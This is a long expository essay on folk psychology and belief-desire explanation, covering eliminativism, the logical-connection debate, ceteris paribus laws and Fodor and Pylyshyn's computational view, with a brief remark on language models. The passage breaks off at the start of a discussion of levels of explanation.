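# Folk psychology, cognitive science and the attribution of beliefs and desires to machines

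## What folk psychology is and what is being asked of it

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions, together with the generalisations on which that practice seems to rely. Nearly everybody does this, mostly without noticing. For example, a woman leaving work hears rain and wants to stay dry on the walk home. Her colleague expects her to take her umbrella, and she does. Since the 1950s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued over what the colleague relied on to predict this, whether it was true, and whether the same way of talking applies to computers.

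His prediction draws on two facts about her, that she believes it is raining and that she wants to stay dry. Each fact pairs an attitude (believing, wanting) with a proposition, something that can be true or false, so philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. The proposition is the content of the state. Different attitudes can have the same content. For example, a gardener may hope that it is raining while the woman believes that it is. Words that describe a state by what it is about, such as "believes that", "wants" and "represents", make up the intentional vocabulary. ("Intentional" is a technical term here that means "about something", not "on purpose".) *The mind as computer* says that observing a brain yields data in the wrong vocabulary, that of synapses rather than thoughts. Much of the dispute is about how the two vocabularies connect, if they do.

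The prediction seems to rest on the generalisation that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. This is a belief-desire generalisation, meaning one that links attitudes to action or to other attitudes. In *What is folk psychology?*, the philosophers Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) give more specific examples, which they expect readers to accept. A normal person who watches a traffic light turn from red to green usually comes to believe that it has turned green. Someone who believes that all scorpions are poisonous and learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion will typically conclude that the pet is poisonous. A person at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one.

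These generalisations look banal, but people can use them to make impressive predictions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor liked the example of a stranger who telephones him in New York from Arizona to invite him to lecture. Fodor accepts and names a flight, and days later the two men meet at an airport thousands of miles away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* quotes his comment that if people predicted the weather this well, nobody would get their feet wet. Stich and Ravenscroft also think that such predictions are right in the vast majority of cases. But none of them offers a count of hits and misses, and the favourite examples are easy ones. The caller could also have predicted Fodor's arrival from the rule of thumb that people who name a flight usually take it.

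### False, empty or unstated

Critics have brought three charges against folk psychology, and it is easy to run them together.

One possibility is that folk psychology is false. A false theory can still be predictively adequate, meaning that its predictions are right often enough to rely on. Sailors, for example, can steer well by tables that put the earth at the centre of the heavens. Eliminativism is the view that folk psychology is so mistaken that there are no beliefs or desires, just as there is no phlogiston or caloric fluid, which chemists and physicists once posited and later dropped. If eliminativism is right, the woman still takes her umbrella, but not because of any belief about rain.

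A different complaint is that folk psychology predicts well because it rules nothing out. Suppose she leaves without the umbrella. The man at the next desk need not give up his generalisation, since he can suppose that she cared less about getting wet than he had thought, or missed the sound of the rain, or had a lift waiting. If some such story is always available, the generalisation is empirically empty, because no observation could count against it. The usual rider "other things being equal", which philosophers call a ceteris paribus clause, makes this worry more serious. *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?* explains that if exceptions are too easy to allow, the law is too easy to confirm and becomes vacuous. Earman and Roberts, in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, hold that nobody has an acceptable account of how laws with this rider escape triviality.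 Their complaint is about hedged laws in general, so it gives no special reason to doubt generalisations about belief and desire. Whether folk psychology escapes the charge of emptiness probably depends on whether the excuses can be checked independently, for instance by finding out whether there was a lift.

The remaining objection is that nobody knows what the principles of folk psychology are, because nobody has written them down. Stich and Ravenscroft remark that if you asked your neighbour for the principles of the theory of mind she has taught her children, she would have no idea what you were talking about.

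These charges are in tension with one another. A generalisation that rules nothing out cannot be false, so a critic cannot bring both of the first two charges against the same generalisation. The lack of an agreed statement of the theory is as much a problem for the critics as for the defenders, since it is hard to show that a theory is false or empty before somebody has said what is in it.

### What it would take to state a generalisation, and to explain it

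In the umbrella example, the generalisation "People do what they believe will get them what they want" is too crude, because people want many things at once and cannot always act. A better version is roughly that if a person wants something, has no stronger conflicting desire, believes that a certain action would bring it about and that she is able to perform it, and knows of no better means, then, other things being equal, she will perform it. Even this leaves out forgetting. Making the generalisation explicit means refining it until someone with no intuitive understanding of people could apply it and get the right answers, and until "other things being equal" covers only exceptions that one could specify, such as fainting on the way to the door.

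Explaining the generalisation is a separate task. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars illustrated this kind of explanation with the physics of gases in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Observation establishes regularities that connect the volume, pressure and temperature of a gas. The kinetic theory then derives counterparts of those regularities from a small set of postulates about unobserved molecules. To explain the woman's behaviour in a similar way, we would need to know what in her moves her hand towards the umbrella stand, and why the causes of her movements so regularly make sense in the light of what she believes and wants. Someone could know every belief-desire generalisation without knowing this, just as someone could know how gases behave without knowing about molecules.

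According to Jones, Mulaire and Stich's *Staving Off Catastrophe* (1991), Fodor's standard for vindicating commonsense psychology is to show that there could be a respectable science whose states meet three conditions. The states must be semantically evaluable, meaning they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must have causal powers. And the implicit generalisations of belief-desire psychology must be largely true of them.

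The three reviewers explain on Fodor's behalf why folk psychology needs a science. Nobody doubts that chairs exist, even though no science has a category for comfortable chairs or Picasso prints, but our reason for accepting beliefs and desires is their role in causal explanations. If no science recognises such states, those explanations are false, and there would be little point in arguing over whether the states exist. This seems right as a reading of Fodor, but it assumes that "she took the umbrella because she thought it was raining" is a causal claim of the kind that a science could confirm or overturn, and some philosophers reject that assumption.

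### Why anyone calls it a theory

Ordinary people do not feel that they are applying a theory when they explain why somebody took an umbrella, especially when they report their own thoughts. The idea that they are applying one owes much to a story in the same essay by Sellars. Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, judged that the story had more impact on the philosophy of mind and the theory of knowledge than any other philosophical science fiction of its half-century.

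Sellars imagines ancestors whose language describes only public objects and their public properties. He calls the language Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, who analysed talk of the mind as talk of how people behave and are disposed to behave. These ancestors can say what a remark means and whether it is true, but they have no words for thoughts. Then a genius called Jones notices that people behave intelligently whether they are thinking out loud or silent. To explain this, he supposes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins with inner episodes, which he models on speech. Suppose a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats. According to Jones, the real cause of the eating, given his hunger, is an inner counterpart of that sentence, which would have led him to eat even if he had said nothing.

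Jones carries meaning over from speech to the inner episodes, so they are about things, just as utterances are. But he does not suppose that there is a hidden tongue or any inner sound.

Jones now teaches the theory to his fellows, who apply it to each other and then to themselves. At first Dick works out what he is thinking as Tom would, by observing Dick's behaviour. Jones then trains him, applauding when Dick says "I am thinking that p" and the behavioural evidence supports it, and frowning when it does not. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his own behaviour, so terms that began as part of a theory are now also used to report one's own thoughts.

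Nobody supposes that this happened. Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* recasts the story as a conditional: if people with certain resources learned a particular theory and were trained in a particular way, they would acquire the concept of a thought. If they could then talk just as people talk now, the ease and confidence with which people report their own beliefs does not show that the reports are infallible. Stich and Ravenscroft draw a more drastic conclusion, which Sellars did not stress. Jones's theory might be a bad one, in which case every report made in its terms could be false. Sellars was more careful about the word "theory" than many who cite him. He wrote that it would be "most misleading" to call concepts of thinking theoretical concepts, and claimed only that the contrast between theoretical and non-theoretical talk helps clarify them.

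An obvious weak point in the story is that Jones taught his theory and nobody teaches it now. Cognitive science supplied a reply, because it most often explains a skill by positing information that guides the skill and that the skilled person need not be able to put into words. Fodor gave an early philosophical account of this in 1968, in which a little man in the head ties shoelaces by looking up the instructions in a library. A serious theory replaces the little man with simpler components, and those with simpler ones still, until the nervous system can perform the remaining operations directly. If people predict each other by using a tacit theory of this kind, we would expect them to be unable to recite it.

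### In the head or on paper

This leaves it unclear what "folk psychology" refers to. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, lists a dozen definitions, including a body of lore, a tacit theory, a repertoire of concepts, and a capacity for practical reasoning combined with some pretend play. She sorts them roughly into those that describe a body of knowledge and those that describe a skill. A person can have one without the other. Many people know the steps for changing a car's oil but would do it badly, and a pitcher may throw an excellent curveball without being able to explain how.

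Stich and Ravenscroft's own distinction has had more influence on the argument about whether beliefs exist. On their internal reading, folk psychology is whatever is stored in people's heads and guides their predictions. On their external reading, it is either the platitudes people readily accept, like the one about the scorpion, or a tidy set of principles from which those platitudes follow. Linguists face the same choice. Some take a grammar to be a system that captures speakers' judgements about which sentences are grammatical, while others hope to describe the rules speakers carry in their heads and use.

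There is some reason to doubt that the two readings refer to the same thing. There are too many platitudes for a person to store each one separately. The platitudes also probably can't fully account for people's predictive skills, which almost certainly draw on information that people could neither state nor recognise.

The choice matters because a claim can be false and a recipe cannot. Suppose that the little man has two books, one containing statements about how minds work and the other containing instructions for using them. The statements may be mistaken. Instructions may serve well or badly, but they are not the sort of thing that is true or false. Stich and Ravenscroft, who had circulated their argument as a technical report in 1993, went through the possibilities in this way:

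| What "folk psychology" refers to | Can it be true or false? |
|---|---|
| Platitudes that people accept | Yes |
| Principles that systematise the platitudes | Yes, though several equally simple systems may fit |
| Statements stored in the head | Yes |
| Stored instructions and no statements | No, though the instructions may presuppose something false |
| A stored network or mental model with no principled translation into sentences | No |

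Simulation theory, a rival account of the skill, holds that people predict behaviour without using a stored theory. On this account, the man at the next desk imagines hearing the rain and wanting to stay dry, runs his own decision-making on these pretend inputs, and predicts that she will do what he would decide to do. Stich had earlier argued that if people predict this way, eliminativism fails, because there is no theory in anyone's head to be false. Ravenscroft persuaded him otherwise, on the grounds that people who predict by simulation still accept the platitudes, and a systematisation of those platitudes could be badly wrong.

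So eliminativists can always find something to attack, but each target presents a problem. The platitudes may play no part in how people actually predict each other. Attacking what is in the head assumes that it includes statements, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Fodor, Pylyshyn and the machines

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) taught philosophy and psychology at MIT until 1986 and spent most of the rest of his career at Rutgers University. He thought that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species", and spent decades arguing that it was not about to happen. His best-known proposal, the language of thought, is that thinking operates on inner symbols with a sentence-like structure. But Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, counts among Fodor's main positions scepticism about whether computation could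 account for the mind's central reasoning.

Some facts about people are not part of psychology, such as how fast a person accelerates when falling. But in *What is Cognitive Science?*, the Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1998) did not think anyone could decide in advance which vocabulary a science of mind would end up using.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were mainly allies, and "the Fodor and Pylyshyn debate" is the one their work set off with several groups of opponents. In their most famous joint work, a 1988 paper, they attacked researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks. Other opponents were eliminativists such as Paul and Patricia Churchland, who hold that there are no beliefs. Interpretationists, with Donald Davidson as the leading example, hold that a creature has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour, and Daniel Dennett defended a related view.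 Neither eliminativism nor interpretationism requires inner sentences.

A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and passes on a number. In most of the computer programs that inspired Fodor and Pylyshyn, a programmer wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. With a network, the programmer instead supplies examples and a training procedure, which gradually adjusts the connection strengths until the outputs are good enough. What the network has learned is spread across a great many numbers, and perhaps no single one of them stands for a sentence.

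Language models are very large neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. People wrote most of the original text and often described beliefs and desires in it, so the models produce fluent explanations of why somebody took an umbrella, as well as sentences that begin "I think". Those sentences are evidence of what the training text was like. Whether they are also evidence of thinking depends on what a belief is, and Fodor and his opponents disagreed about that before language models existed.

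## Whether belief-desire generalisations are laws or truisms, from the 1950s

In the 1950s and early 1960s, many philosophers denied that "She took the umbrella because she wanted to stay dry" gives the cause of anything. Their main reason was that trying to get a thing when you think you can get it seems to be part of what "wanting" it means. Suppose that whenever it rains, a woman hears the rain, has an umbrella within reach, knows it would keep her dry, has nothing against carrying it, and walks out without it. At some point we would stop saying that she wants to stay dry. But a cause and its effect are supposed to be separate things whose connection we discover by observation. If the meaning of the words already links wanting to acting, it seems that wanting cannot cause acting.

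### The logical-connection argument and Davidson's reply

Philosophers call this the logical-connection argument. A. I. Melden gave a well-known version in his 1961 book *Free Action*, using the example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden thought that we explain the movement by redescribing it as signalling. We then understand its point from the rules of the road, and describing causes inside the driver would add nothing. On this view the belief-desire generalisation is a truism, rather like the statement that bachelors are unmarried, so no experiment could confirm it and no future brain science could refute it.

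Donald Davidson replied in 1963 with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", now the opening chapter of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He started from a possibility that Melden's account leaves out, that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the woman wants to stay dry and also wants to return the umbrella to its owner, who lives on her way home. Either desire would make it sensible to take the umbrella, but she may have acted on only one. We can't find out which by redescribing what she did, because both descriptions fit. Davidson thought the difference was causal, and that his opponents had no alternative account of the word "because".

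As for the link in meaning, he pointed out that causation relates events, while logical connections hold between descriptions of events. If it is true that A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B". The statement then becomes "The cause of B caused B", which is true by logic alone, but A still caused B. So the state we describe as wanting to stay dry could cause her to take the umbrella even if the description were partly about taking umbrellas.

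Davidson also doubted that the link is as tight as the argument requires. "Soluble" comes close to meaning "dissolves in water", and one test is enough to tell whether it applies, but there is no single test for wanting. A desire shows in a person's feelings and in actions that it does nothing to justify, and she usually knows what she wants without consulting any evidence.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote on causation in the law, raised a different difficulty. To say that a man acted because somebody threatened him does not imply that he would do the same if the circumstances recurred, yet ordinary causal statements do seem to imply such a generalisation. Davidson answered that a causal statement implies that some law covers the events, but the law need not use the same words as the statement. He imagined a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe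 reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. It would be silly to look for a law about events reported on those pages, and only slightly less silly to look for one about hurricanes and catastrophes.

I think this shows that the logical-connection argument fails to prove that reasons are not causes. It does not show that belief-desire generalisations are laws, and Davidson thought they were not.

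### Davidson's case against strict psychological laws

Davidson argued in 1963 that generalisations about what people do when they want one thing cannot be refined into a theory that predicts actions, because people weigh considerations against each other. When we look back at an action, we pick out *the* reason for it, but at the time it was usually one reason among several. A predictive theory would have to measure the relative force of all of them.

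In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson went further and claimed that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. He called rough generalisations "homonomic" if they can be improved in their own vocabulary, as when a physicist who finds exceptions to a rule about pressure adds conditions about temperature or density. He called them "heteronomic" if they suggest that there is an exact law at work, but one we could state only in a different vocabulary. He put most practical knowledge in this second class, including what we know about reasons and actions.

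To explain why, Davidson compared belief with length. One principle of measurement, which looks like a truism, is that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. We might test whether one rod is longer than another by laying them side by side and seeing if it sticks out. Together, the principle and the test rule out something we might conceivably observe, namely three rods A, B and C such that A sticks out beyond B, B beyond C, and C beyond A. If we seemed to find such rods, we could give up the principle, give up the test, or decide that the rods had changed shape. Davidson saw no need to call either the principle or the test a definition and the other a discovery.

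The same may be true of the umbrella example. "People do what they believe will get them what they want" is perhaps close to a truism by itself, but combined with some way of telling what a particular woman believes and wants, it rules out some of the things she might do. This is a good reason not to treat "law" and "truism" as mutually exclusive.

Length has principles like these too, yet physics has strict laws about it, so Davidson needed a further difference between the physical and the mental, and he found it in rationality. He argued that we can't assign beliefs to someone one at a time, because each belief makes sense only alongside other beliefs, preferences and intentions. We also have to find the person largely consistent, and right about most things by our own standards, or we can't make sense of what she believes. We don't have to find rationality in the objects that physics studies.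 He conceded that nothing he said on this point deserved to be called a proof.

Campbell (1993), in *Reasons, Causes, and Eliminative Materialism*, endorses an objection by Ted Honderich to the way Davidson keeps the word "because" in explanations of action. On Davidson's view, the agent's desire to stay dry is identical with some physical event in her, and the strict laws concern only physical properties. It then seems that the event moved her arm because of its physical properties, and that its being a desire to stay dry made no difference.

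### Churchland's formula and the umbrella

In 1970, Paul Churchland tried to state the central law of folk psychology, though in 1981 he would argue that folk psychology is false. As Campbell sets it out, the law has six conditions. If a person X meets all of them for an action and a goal, X performs the action because X wants the goal. The right-hand column below shows what the man at the next desk could say if he predicted that the woman would take her umbrella and she left without it.

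| Churchland's condition | In the umbrella case | An excuse for the failed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X wanted the goal | She wanted to stay dry | She did not mind getting wet |
| X believed that the action was a way to achieve it in the circumstances | She believed that taking the umbrella would keep her dry | She thought the umbrella was broken, or had not noticed the rain |
| X knew of no other way that X liked as much or more | She had no equally good way of staying dry | She had a raincoat in her bag |
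| X had no other want that overrode this one | Nothing mattered more to her just then | She was about to miss her train |
| X knew how to perform the action | She knew how to get the umbrella out of the stand | The stand had a new lock |
| X was able to perform it | She could pick it up | Her arms were full of files |

Churchland had a further argument that the explanation depends on the law. William Dray, a philosopher of history, held that we explain an action by showing that it was reasonable given what the agent believed and wanted, and that this involves no laws. Churchland considered someone who boils water because he wants coffee. Boiling the water and raising its vapour pressure to a certain value are one event under two descriptions. If he has never heard of vapour pressure, he did not raise it for a reason. Yet his wanting coffee still helps to explain why it rose. Churchland concluded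 that the explanation does not work by showing that what happened was reasonable. Dray also needs the last two conditions, since someone can have excellent reasons for doing a thing and not know how to do it, but these conditions do not make the action more reasonable.

The formula improves on "People do what they believe will get them what they want", but it still leaves out forgetting. If the woman meets all six conditions at five o'clock and forgets the umbrella at five past, either the formula is false or "believed" has to mean something like "had in mind at the time", and then we need a way of telling what she had in mind. One could also read the six conditions as a checklist for a complete explanation rather than a law.

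The formula and the six facts about her together imply that she takes the umbrella. If she leaves without it, the colleague can conclude that at least one of these seven things is wrong, but logic alone does not determine which. Critics call the formula empty because he can always keep it and give up one of the facts instead, for example by deciding that she had a different belief.

The colleague has less freedom to reinterpret her behaviour than he seems to because, as Davidson argued, an ascribed belief or desire has to fit the rest of what she does. Suppose he decides that she doesn't mind getting wet. Ten minutes later he sees her standing under an awning, and then running to the bus stop with a newspaper over her head. He could add that she was waiting for a friend and that she likes running. But no friend came, and she takes the lift to the first floor every morning, which suggests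 that she doesn't like running. Each new explanation has implications for her other actions, and after a few of them it is much simpler to accept that she wanted to stay dry and had forgotten the umbrella.

This limit is real but incomplete. It depends on her wanting roughly the same things from one hour to the next, so it does little to rule out a passing whim. It also depends on assuming that she is fairly rational. And Davidson accepted that several sets of beliefs and desires might fit everything she does about equally well, with no objective grounds for choosing between them. It is therefore much easier to excuse a single failed prediction than a long run of them.

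### Smedslund, Rosenberg and the charge of emptiness

In the late 1970s the Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund revived the suspicion that psychology deals in truisms, arguing that much of what his colleagues presented as findings consisted of conceptual truths. His first major target, in 1978, was Albert Bandura's theory of self-efficacy, which concerns people's beliefs about whether they can do what a task requires. Smedslund restated the theory as a list of theorems and argued that they follow from the ordinary meanings of words like "believe", "want" and "try". In his view, if someone wants to do a thing, believes she can, and has no reason against it, she will try, and an experiment that seemed to refute this would only show that the experimenter had measured the wrong thing. He later called such research "pseudoempirical".

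Smedslund was probably right that some psychological generalisations are true by definition, and psychologists should find that uncomfortable. But the meaning of "believe" does not settle what changes people's beliefs about themselves. Bandura's group studied people who were afraid of snakes, comparing those who handled one with guidance to those who only watched somebody else do it. You can't work out from the concepts alone which group will gain more confidence. Smedslund tended to regard results like these as local facts about particular people, too dependent on circumstances to be laws. That seems too pessimistic about psychology in general. Several short study sessions usually work better than one long one, and people may mishear a consonant while watching a mouth form a different one. Neither is a conceptual truth, and both hold fairly widely.

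Stich and Ravenscroft report that eliminativists usually concede that folk psychology contains norms and definitions but insist that it is still a causal theory. I think eliminativists are entitled to this view, because Davidson's example of the rods shows that a set of statements can include near-truisms and still rule something out.

In his 1988 book *Philosophy of Social Science*, the American philosopher Alexander Rosenberg made a different complaint, that nobody can improve the belief-desire generalisation. To improve a generalisation, we have to find cases where it fails and work out what is special about them. To find such cases here, we have to know what someone believed and wanted without relying on the generalisation itself. But when we infer from someone's taking an umbrella that she thought it was raining, we assume that she wanted to stay dry and that people act on what they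 believe and want. Asking her does not solve the problem, because answering is another action. We accept her answer as true only if we suppose that she wants to tell us the truth and believes that those words will do it.

Physicists once had a similar difficulty with temperature, because if our only thermometers use mercury, we can't discover with them that mercury expands unevenly. They solved it by building thermometers that work on other principles. To some extent we can do the same for beliefs, since we can often predict what a person will believe from what is in front of her. The colleague can sit in her chair and check whether the rain is audible from there. Desires are harder, but the number of hours since someone last drank is a fair guide to thirst. Rosenberg's argument therefore seems to me too strong as it stands. His historical point, that the generalisation has hardly changed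 since antiquity, is harder to dismiss. Churchland's extra conditions are an improvement, and so perhaps are later models that attach probabilities to beliefs and numerical strengths to desires, but this is modest progress for two thousand years.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett holds that a generalisation about beliefs and desires explains something only if the same information would have justified a prediction. He imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. All of them, and no others that he knows, divide their city government into wards. "Joe hates cities with wards" sums up the cases, but it does not explain why he hates Detroit or give us any reason to expect that he will hate the next city with wards he visits.

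An animal that hunts rabbits responds to many sights, sounds and smells, and it runs, digs or keeps still as the case requires. No single physical mechanism is likely to cover all of this behaviour, but "It does what it thinks will get it a rabbit" does. If a chameleon's tongue shot out in response to one simple visual trigger, Bennett would drop the talk of thoughts and goals. His test also requires that the animal's ways of getting rabbits belong together for some reason other than coincidence, for example because evolution selected them for that result or because the animal learns from experience. We may then expect it to go after rabbits in ways we have not yet seen. Where it applies, this is a fairly convincing answer to the charge that belief-desire generalisations are empty, but it requires us to make the new predictions and check them, which armchair defenders of folk psychology rarely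 do.

### The dispute over "other things being equal"

Churchland's six conditions do not cover every exception, and probably no finite list would. *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007) mentions distraction and sudden brain haemorrhage, and adds that nobody can say exactly where the list ends. So defenders of psychological laws add the rider "other things being equal", and in the 1990s philosophers argued at length about whether a statement with this rider has any content.

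Jerry Fodor's work depended heavily on laws that hold only "other things being equal". Wallis (1994) points out in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Psychological Explanations* that Fodor thought all laws outside basic physics are qualified in this way, and that he also used such laws in his theory of how a thought comes to be about something.

Stephen Schiffer opened the exchange in 1991 with *Ceteris paribus laws*, which asked what "Other things being equal, people do what they believe will get them what they want" is supposed to state. If "other things being equal" stands for a definite list of conditions, nobody knows the list, and there is no reason to think that our use of the words picks one out. If it means "unless something prevents it", with no limit on what may count as prevention, the sentence is trivial. Schiffer concluded that there are no hedged psychological laws. He did not think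 this discredited psychology, because he thought psychological explanations did not need such laws.

Fodor's reply, published in the same year, assumes that different physical states can play the role of one psychological state. Fischer notes that the reply has force only on this assumption. Suppose the woman's belief and desire consist, on this occasion, in some state of her brain. That state alone does not guarantee that she takes the umbrella, since she might faint, but it does when combined with further conditions, such as steady blood pressure and working nerves in her arm. Fodor called such further conditions a "completer" if they would not be enough without the brain state. Roughly, he counted a hedged law as true if every physical state that can play the psychological role has a completer. He also allowed a few physical states that lack one, if they have completers for most of the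 other laws about the same psychological state.

Fodor's account faces a difficulty because almost any pairing of a brain state with a behaviour will have a completer, a further condition that, together with the state, guarantees the behaviour. Some condition would presumably make a woman in that state whistle, and another would keep her from whistling. The account then seems to allow both "Other things being equal, people who want to stay dry whistle" and its opposite. Peter Mott objected in 1992 that the framework leads to inconsistency, and this example suggests how it might.

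Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried a different approach in a 1995 paper subtitled "Saving Ceteris Paribus Laws from Vacuity", which Strevens discusses in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* (2012). They required that whenever the law fails, some factor explains both the failure and something else, but they did not try to specify the exceptions in advance. Requiring the factor to explain something else is meant to block excuses whose only support is the failure itself.

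Suppose the woman leaves without her umbrella, and the man at the next desk says she was wearing headphones and didn't hear the rain. I think this is a good excuse, because the headphones also explain why she didn't answer when he said goodnight, and he could have noticed them whether or not she took the umbrella. Now suppose he says instead that on her way to the door she had a sudden wish to get wet, which vanished before she reached the street. If the wish affected nothing else, I think this is a bad excuse, and someone who relies on such excuses is not defending a law.

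A condition can separate good excuses from bad ones and still admit bad laws. Earman and Roberts objected with the example "Other things being equal, all spherical objects conduct electricity." A wooden ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains many other things about the ball. The same is true of every other ball that fails to conduct. So the statement meets the condition, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

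We still need some assurance that the first half of the generalisation matters to the second. We can test this in the umbrella case. If the colleague tells her that the rain has stopped and she believes him, she will probably leave the umbrella behind. But reshaping the wooden ball does not change its conductivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* observes that we can still use generalisations with exceptions to work out what would happen if things were different, and to bring about changes. Folk psychology does fairly well by this standard, whether or not we call its generalisations laws.

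Earman and Roberts would not call belief-desire generalisations laws. In their view, fundamental physics has strict laws, which carry no riders, and other sciences do better to report statistical associations in specified populations. Peter Lipton had begun *All Else Being Equal* with the claim that most laws are hedged. In a 2002 paper, Earman, Roberts and Smith quoted him alongside a similar remark by Michael Morreau and replied that, put crudely, there are no hedged laws. Much of this dispute is about the word "law". The substantive question is whether a hedged statement has a definite content, and Strevens has a promising suggestion. On his account, the rider refers to the conditions under which some underlying mechanism produces the regularity, and a scientist can refer to those conditions before knowing what they are. If that is right, how much content the umbrella generalisation has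 depends on whether there is a suitable mechanism in people's heads.

### Cummins on explaining without laws

In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Robert Cummins says he thinks the search for psychological laws rests on a mistake about explanation. He traces the mistake to the model that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948, on which we explain an event by deducing it from laws and the initial circumstances. Cummins objects that a law often just restates in general terms what we wanted to understand. In Molière's play, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Cummins sees little difference between this and citing the law that animals repeat what brings rewards to explain why a pigeon pecks a key more often when pecking brings food. Psychologists themselves tend to call their laws "effects", which are things to be explained.

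Cummins also argues that people can predict something without being able to explain it, and vice versa. Sailors used tables to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the tables. We understand well enough why a falling leaf swirls, but we have no hope of predicting its path. So the colleague's success in predicting the umbrella does not show that he can explain it, and his failures would not show that there is no explanation.

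Cummins holds that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language or making plans. They do this by functional analysis, which breaks a capacity down into simpler ones, much as Fodor replaced his little man with simpler components. We can explain how a factory assembles a car by describing the simple job each worker or machine does and the order of the jobs, without citing any law about car factories. Similarly, we might explain how the woman manages to stay dry by analysing her capacity into recognising the sound of rain, keeping a goal in mind, recalling where the umbrella is, and comparing it with other ways of getting home.

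Laws, or effects, still help decide between rival analyses. Cummins describes two machines that multiply. One uses the method children learn at school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. They give the same answers, but the second takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, and the first does not. The delay matters because it is evidence of how the machine works, and nobody would build a theory just to explain it.

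This makes explanation depend much less on the belief-desire generalisation, but someone who analyses the woman's capacity in terms of beliefs and desires still assumes that these states interact in certain ways. Cummins remarks that people seldom state such assumptions, because everybody takes them for granted. Capacities also need the rider "other things being equal". Cummins includes it when he explains what it is for salt to be soluble, writing that the salt would dissolve in water, other things being equal. The simpler capacities in an analysis will need the same rider, but a good analysis should predict many of its own exceptions. An account of how the woman keeps a goal in mind, for example, should let us predict when she is likely to forget her umbrella.

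## Fodor and Pylyshyn's case for a science of belief and desire, 1968 to 1987

If we cite the woman's goals and memories to explain how she stays dry, we are still describing her by what her mental states are about. Zenon Pylyshyn thought psychologists had to describe people this way. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he argued that some regularities in behaviour can be stated only in intentional vocabulary. Jerry Fodor agreed, and from 1968 onwards he tried to work out what kind of mechanism could produce such regularities in a physical object.

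### The next digit

Pylyshyn gives the example of a street accident. A pedestrian steps into the road in front of a fast-moving car, and the driver brakes, skids and hits a pole. The pedestrian hesitates, looks through the driver's window, runs to a telephone box and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the North American emergency number can predict that he will dial another 1.

Suppose we try to predict this from a purely physical description. His finger has made two movements, but they would be the same if he were ringing a friend whose number begins with 91. The light and sound that reached him are no better guide. A witness across the road would have received different light and sound and might have made the same call, as might someone who only heard about the crash from a passer-by. He could also respond differently, by asking a shopkeeper to ring or waving down a police car. The causes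 have little in common physically, and neither do the effects. But each cause leads someone to believe that a driver is hurt, and he expects each action to bring help. If we know that he believes a driver is hurt, wants help for the driver and knows the number, we can easily predict the next digit.

A telephone company could also predict the next digit from a table of the digits that usually follow 9 and 1, so predicting it correctly proves little. But the table can't predict that the man will run into a shop if the telephone is dead. Pylyshyn could accept that physics can in principle predict every movement of the man's finger. But that prediction would cover only this man, with his particular brain and his position on the pavement. We would have to start again for the next witness, and we would never learn what the two had in common.

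Pylyshyn later made the same point with a poster that offers students money to take part in an experiment. The experimenter can predict that some students will turn up, and she could still predict this if she reworded the poster without changing its meaning. The possible rewordings are unlimited, and they share no physical property that distinguishes them from other sentences. Behaviourists recruited their own subjects with posters like this, although they officially rejected explanations that relied on meaning.

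He thought everyday psychology was a good way to predict what people do. He told a lecture audience that they had come because they believed there would be a talk in that room, and that this was literally true. He said they would have stayed away if they had thought the announcement was a practical joke or had heard about a bomb scare. He asked how often scientific psychology makes predictions this reliable.

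Fodor and Pylyshyn's case does not imply that folk psychology is true as it stands. Pylyshyn thought that scientists would very likely have to drop categories such as "voluntary" and "conscious". In *Rules and Representations*, a talk on Noam Chomsky's influence, Pylyshyn (1988) compared beliefs and goals with atoms and molecules. He took all of them to be hypotheses about what exists, which can turn out to be false, and said that the psychological ones were far more tentative.

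Our prediction about the witness also depends on things we would hardly think to mention, such as that people who crash may be injured and that a telephone can summon an ambulance. A programmer would have to supply all of this for a computer to make the same prediction. Psychologists who wanted to make folk psychology explicit took an interest in computers partly because there is no sympathetic reader to fill the gaps in a program.

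### Three levels of explanation

Explanations that mention beliefs raise an old puzzle about how something that does not exist could help to explain what people did. King Arthur's knights set out because they wanted to find the Holy Grail, and this could be true even if there was no grail. Pylyshyn answered that people carry physical codes for what they believe and want, and that the physical form of these codes causes behaviour. He said cognitive scientists took this so much for granted that they rarely discussed it.

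He pointed to computers as proof that this is possible. A program that contains information about diseases can take in a patient's symptoms and produce a diagnosis. We can explain the diagnosis by what the program's codes stand for, even though the laws of physics determine everything that happens inside the machine.

Pylyshyn therefore distinguished three levels at which we can explain what a person or a computer does. One of his examples was a computer that runs a model of the economy and makes a bad forecast. The last column of the table shows the same three levels for the witness.

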